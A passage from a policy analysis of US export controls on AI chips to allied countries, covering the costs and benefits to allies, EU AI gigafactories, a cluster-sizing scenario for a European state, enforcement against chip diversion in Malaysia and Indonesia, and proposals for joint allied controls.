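Brazil has the most reason to be puzzled, because BIS never explained why it listed the country. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes this omission and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center. If so, the rule is poorly targeted, because BIS already required a license for any Chinese-owned buyer in Brazil and the listing mainly adds buyers with no Chinese owner. One of them could be the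 federal government, which wants to buy a supercomputer. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the rule may affect that purchase, along with private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through a program called Redata.

### What the limits cost

The cost of delay is the easiest to estimate. If an owner borrowed the full $2 billion cost of a building at 6 percent and the chips arrived six months late, the interest for those months would be $60 million. For an AI developer, falling behind is worse. If the largest site in the world keeps doubling in size every seven months, a cluster that would have been a quarter of the largest site's size on time would be only about a seventh of it after a six-month delay.

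Delay also deters lenders who have no view on export policy. One investment banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts a probe. An honest operator can do little except hire lawyers, and a small one may not be able to afford them.

The limits also push countries toward American operators, which can get chips faster in places such as Johor. American courts have jurisdiction over those companies wherever the chips are. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never get French data without French approval. A country that wants local computing to keep hospital or tax records under its own law could get the computing from an American operator, but the records could still be within reach of American courts.

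An ally that wants its own companies to run the clusters has to accept US government oversight of them. The 2025 conditions for approved operators included chip counts every six months, audits, and checks on employees' past work for Chinese organizations. A European company would have to reconcile some of these conditions with European data protection law. Governments may worry more about exposing commercial information. A full list of who uses a country's largest cluster, and for how much, would be very useful to an American competitor, and the ally has to trust BIS not to share it.

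Allies also fear being cut off from American technology. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, all of which had been on the favored list for chips a year earlier. He withdrew the threat within days.

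Washington can't easily switch off a cluster in Denmark, since chips that a Danish company owns and runs would go on working without American permission. But it can stop the supply of new chips, and a cluster that gets none falls behind quickly. Even a small chance of losing that supply matters to a government planning ten years ahead.

### What allies get in return

Allies also gain from the limits, though the gains are harder to measure than the costs. The clearest gain is help against smuggling, which hurts a trading country's reputation as well as American security. A license application shows the authorities who is buying the chips, where they will be and who will use them. Malaysia has no import license for AI chips and doesn't require data centers to name their end users, so it doesn't collect this information itself. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips leaving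 the country, but smugglers won't apply for them. According to a headline in The Straits Times, Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so that it can enforce the curbs.

The United States has not always readily shared what it knows about chip diversion. Singapore's home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that it had received only limited American help with its investigation of Megaspeed. A country that has to accept controls because of diversion could reasonably expect that information.

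Security conditions also make sites safer, which benefits the host as well as the American developer. If a Polish hospital runs its records system in a building with vetted staff and a yearly outside audit, criminals will find it harder to break in. Many operators would not pay for these measures without pressure.

Preferred access can be very valuable while chips are scarce. Chips that capped countries don't get are available to others, and the favored countries would have been among the first to get them. The UAE's approved companies now have similar access. But preferred access is valuable only relative to the access other countries have, so the United States can't give it to everyone.

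American officials tend to prefer the argument that allies share in an American lead over China. It is strongest for countries such as Japan and Poland, which rely on the United States for their defense and would be worse off if a hostile military had better AI. It is weaker as an argument for accepting a cap, because Poland's security doesn't obviously improve when Polish companies have fewer chips, unless those chips would have ended up in China. An ally could support strict controls on China and still object to every limit on itself, which was close to the Commission's position in 2025.

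### What an ally can do

An ally can accept the terms, bargain for better ones, let American companies build the clusters, build public clusters, or buy from another supplier. Most governments do several of these at once.

In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. At $45,000 per GB300, $40 billion buys about 890,000 chips. Neither promise is firm, since the Commission doesn't buy chips for Europe's companies and the United States promised only to try.

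The EU is also planning public clusters, which it calls AI gigafactories. In February 2025 the Commission announced four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. By that June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries and more than 3 million chips. EU governments adopted the legal basis in January 2026, but the formal competition for sites had not started by then. Each gigafactory would have about four times as many chips as Europe's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

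If all five sites bought GB300s, the chips alone would cost $22.5 billion, roughly the whole fund. Private investors would have to pay for most of the other costs, and they will want customers.

The gigafactories would make Europe less independent than people often suggest. European operators would benefit from deciding whose jobs run and which laws apply. But the chips would almost certainly be American designs, so the sites would depend on Washington's permission just as a private cluster does. If anything, a future American rule could single out five very large sites more easily than hundreds of small ones.

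Buying chips from non-American suppliers is not yet a serious alternative at this scale. Huawei makes too few chips, and in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Europe has chip designers, but none that could fill a gigafactory. For now, using Nvidia chips in another country's cluster is more practical.

### A European state that wants 100,000 chips

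Suppose a state such as Portugal or the Czech Republic, outside the ten favored EU members, wants a cluster of 100,000 GB300s. The chips would cost about $4.5 billion and draw 140 megawatts before cooling. They come to

100,000 × 60,000 = 6 billion TPP

and could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, in 16-bit numbers and at 40 percent of top speed. The state's prospects under each set of rules look like this:

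| Option | 2025 caps | March 2026 draft | Rules now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the terms | 13,200 chips through 2027 | All 100,000, after preclearance and perhaps inspections | All 100,000, without a license |
| Bargain | 26,300 chips, or more through approved national operators | Needed only above 200,000 chips | Useful mainly as insurance |
| Host American operators | Possible if two or more share the country | Same review, by each company's total in the country | No license, but no advantage over a local operator |
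| Build a public cluster | Same cap as a private buyer | Same review as a private buyer | No license; money is the main obstacle |
| Buy elsewhere | Rent from a favored neighbor, or buy most of a year's output from Huawei | The same, with less reason to | Little reason to, except to reduce dependence |

The caps would have forced the state to compromise. With a fully doubled allocation, it could have had 99,800 H100s instead of 26,300 GB300s, plus 200 more H100s under the exception for small orders. That would have given it the 100,000 chips it wanted, but only 40 percent of the training speed.

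An agreement with Washington could also have let national companies become approved operators. Each company could have had at most 84,400 GB300s in 2027, so a state that wanted 100,000 would have needed a second company for the remaining 15,600. This was probably the best option for a state that wanted local control, but it would have taken until 2027, and both companies would have had to meet all the security conditions.

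The 7 percent limit per country would have constrained American operators. To put 100,000 GB300s in Portugal, a company would have needed the TPP of 5.4 million H100s worldwide. The five largest owners of AI computing power average roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents each, which would have allowed each about 52,000 GB300s there. Two companies of that size could together have just reached 100,000, if neither had any other chips in the country.

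A public gigafactory in Germany might have been the easiest solution. Germany had no cap, and the state could have paid for a share of the computing time. The location would have mattered little to German researchers, but it would have mattered to politicians because the jobs, the tax revenue and the power to shut the facility down would all have been in Germany.

The March draft was much less strict on a cluster of this size, but not on its growth. To keep pace with the largest sites, a state would have had to double its cluster within about seven months, which would have brought it to the 200,000-chip level. It would then have had to negotiate with Washington and invest in American AI. If "matching" investment meant a dollar for a dollar, the investment would have started at about $9 billion, twice the price of the original chips.

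Under current rules, the state's main concern is who rents its chips. The cluster can rent 200 GB300s, or 0.2 percent of its chips, to Chinese companies before chips for the site require a license. A public cluster for universities could easily operate within that limit.

The present rules are by far the most generous of the three, but they give buyers the least certainty. The Commerce Secretary can suddenly add countries to the license list, as Singapore and Brazil have just seen. The caps at least gave buyers a number they could plan around through 2027. A finance minister with $4.5 billion to spend might reasonably accept some inspections in return for a written commitment on supply.

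### Enforcing limits without the hosts

The United States can control the sale of new chips largely on its own because chipmakers depend on American designs and machines. The Diffusion Rule did not need any ally's agreement to become law.

Once chips have arrived abroad, Washington needs local governments' help to enforce its limits. American officials can't force their way into a building there, and local authorities control customs records, company registers and arrests. In 2026, the FBI asked Indonesia to help trace Megaspeed's chips, and Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary. Ang reports that they found server racks with the GPUs missing, which suggested that the GPUs had never been installed there.

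The effect of American limits depends heavily on the host government's attitude, as Malaysia's handling of Megaspeed shows. On November 10, Malaysia's trade minister said that the company's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country and had not cleared anyone. On November 24, Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia responded by telling data centers not to host, lease space to or serve them. The blacklist mainly restricts what suppliers can send to a company, so Malaysia's instruction added a limit on where the companies could run their chips.

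Countries cooperated partly because they were afraid of losing their chips. But an official who is only afraid will do what Washington asks and no more. The most useful information, such as a customs officer's suspicion about a new shell company, tends to come from people who think the problem is theirs too.

### Joint rules

Under joint controls, allied governments would adopt similar rules on large clusters and enforce them under their own law. The Netherlands and Japan set a precedent in 2023 by introducing their own restrictions on chipmaking machines after the United States asked them to. In September 2024, BIS created a license exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls on quantum computers, certain chipmaking equipment and some other technologies, so exporters can ship those goods to them without an American license. BIS could create a similar exception for AI chips, so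 that a country that checks buyers and tenants as strictly as BIS does would get its chips without a license or a cap.

The biggest practical benefit would be controlling rentals. BIS can't enforce a limit on the total that one Chinese customer rents, because it lacks reports from cloud companies abroad. If thirty governments each collected reports from their own companies and shared them, the limit could be enforced. European companies would also be reporting to their own regulators, which would remove much of the objection to disclosure.

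Allies would also get a say in the thresholds, and probably some protection against sudden changes. That protection is likely to be the hardest part to negotiate. An ally that adopts strict controls gives up Chinese customers, and will want Washington to promise not to cut off its chip supply during a dispute over Greenland or steel. American presidents don't like to give up leverage, and one president's promise doesn't bind the next unless Congress writes it into law.

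The other objection is that joint rules are slow and weak. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, has 42 members and works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any new control. A smaller group would avoid that but would still have to wait for the EU's 27 members to agree, while AI chips improve every year. The United States could keep its own rules in place in the meantime and lift them for each country as it joins.

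The EU has already said it intends to align its security requirements with the American ones, and Japan has done something similar for chipmaking machines. Malaysia would be harder to bring into a joint system. It says it will not shut out Chinese investors, and half of its data center capacity serves the Chinese market. It would give up far more than Portugal by joining, in return for chips that Portugal can already buy without a license. Any joint system meant to cover the places where diversion happens will have to offer Malaysia a better deal.
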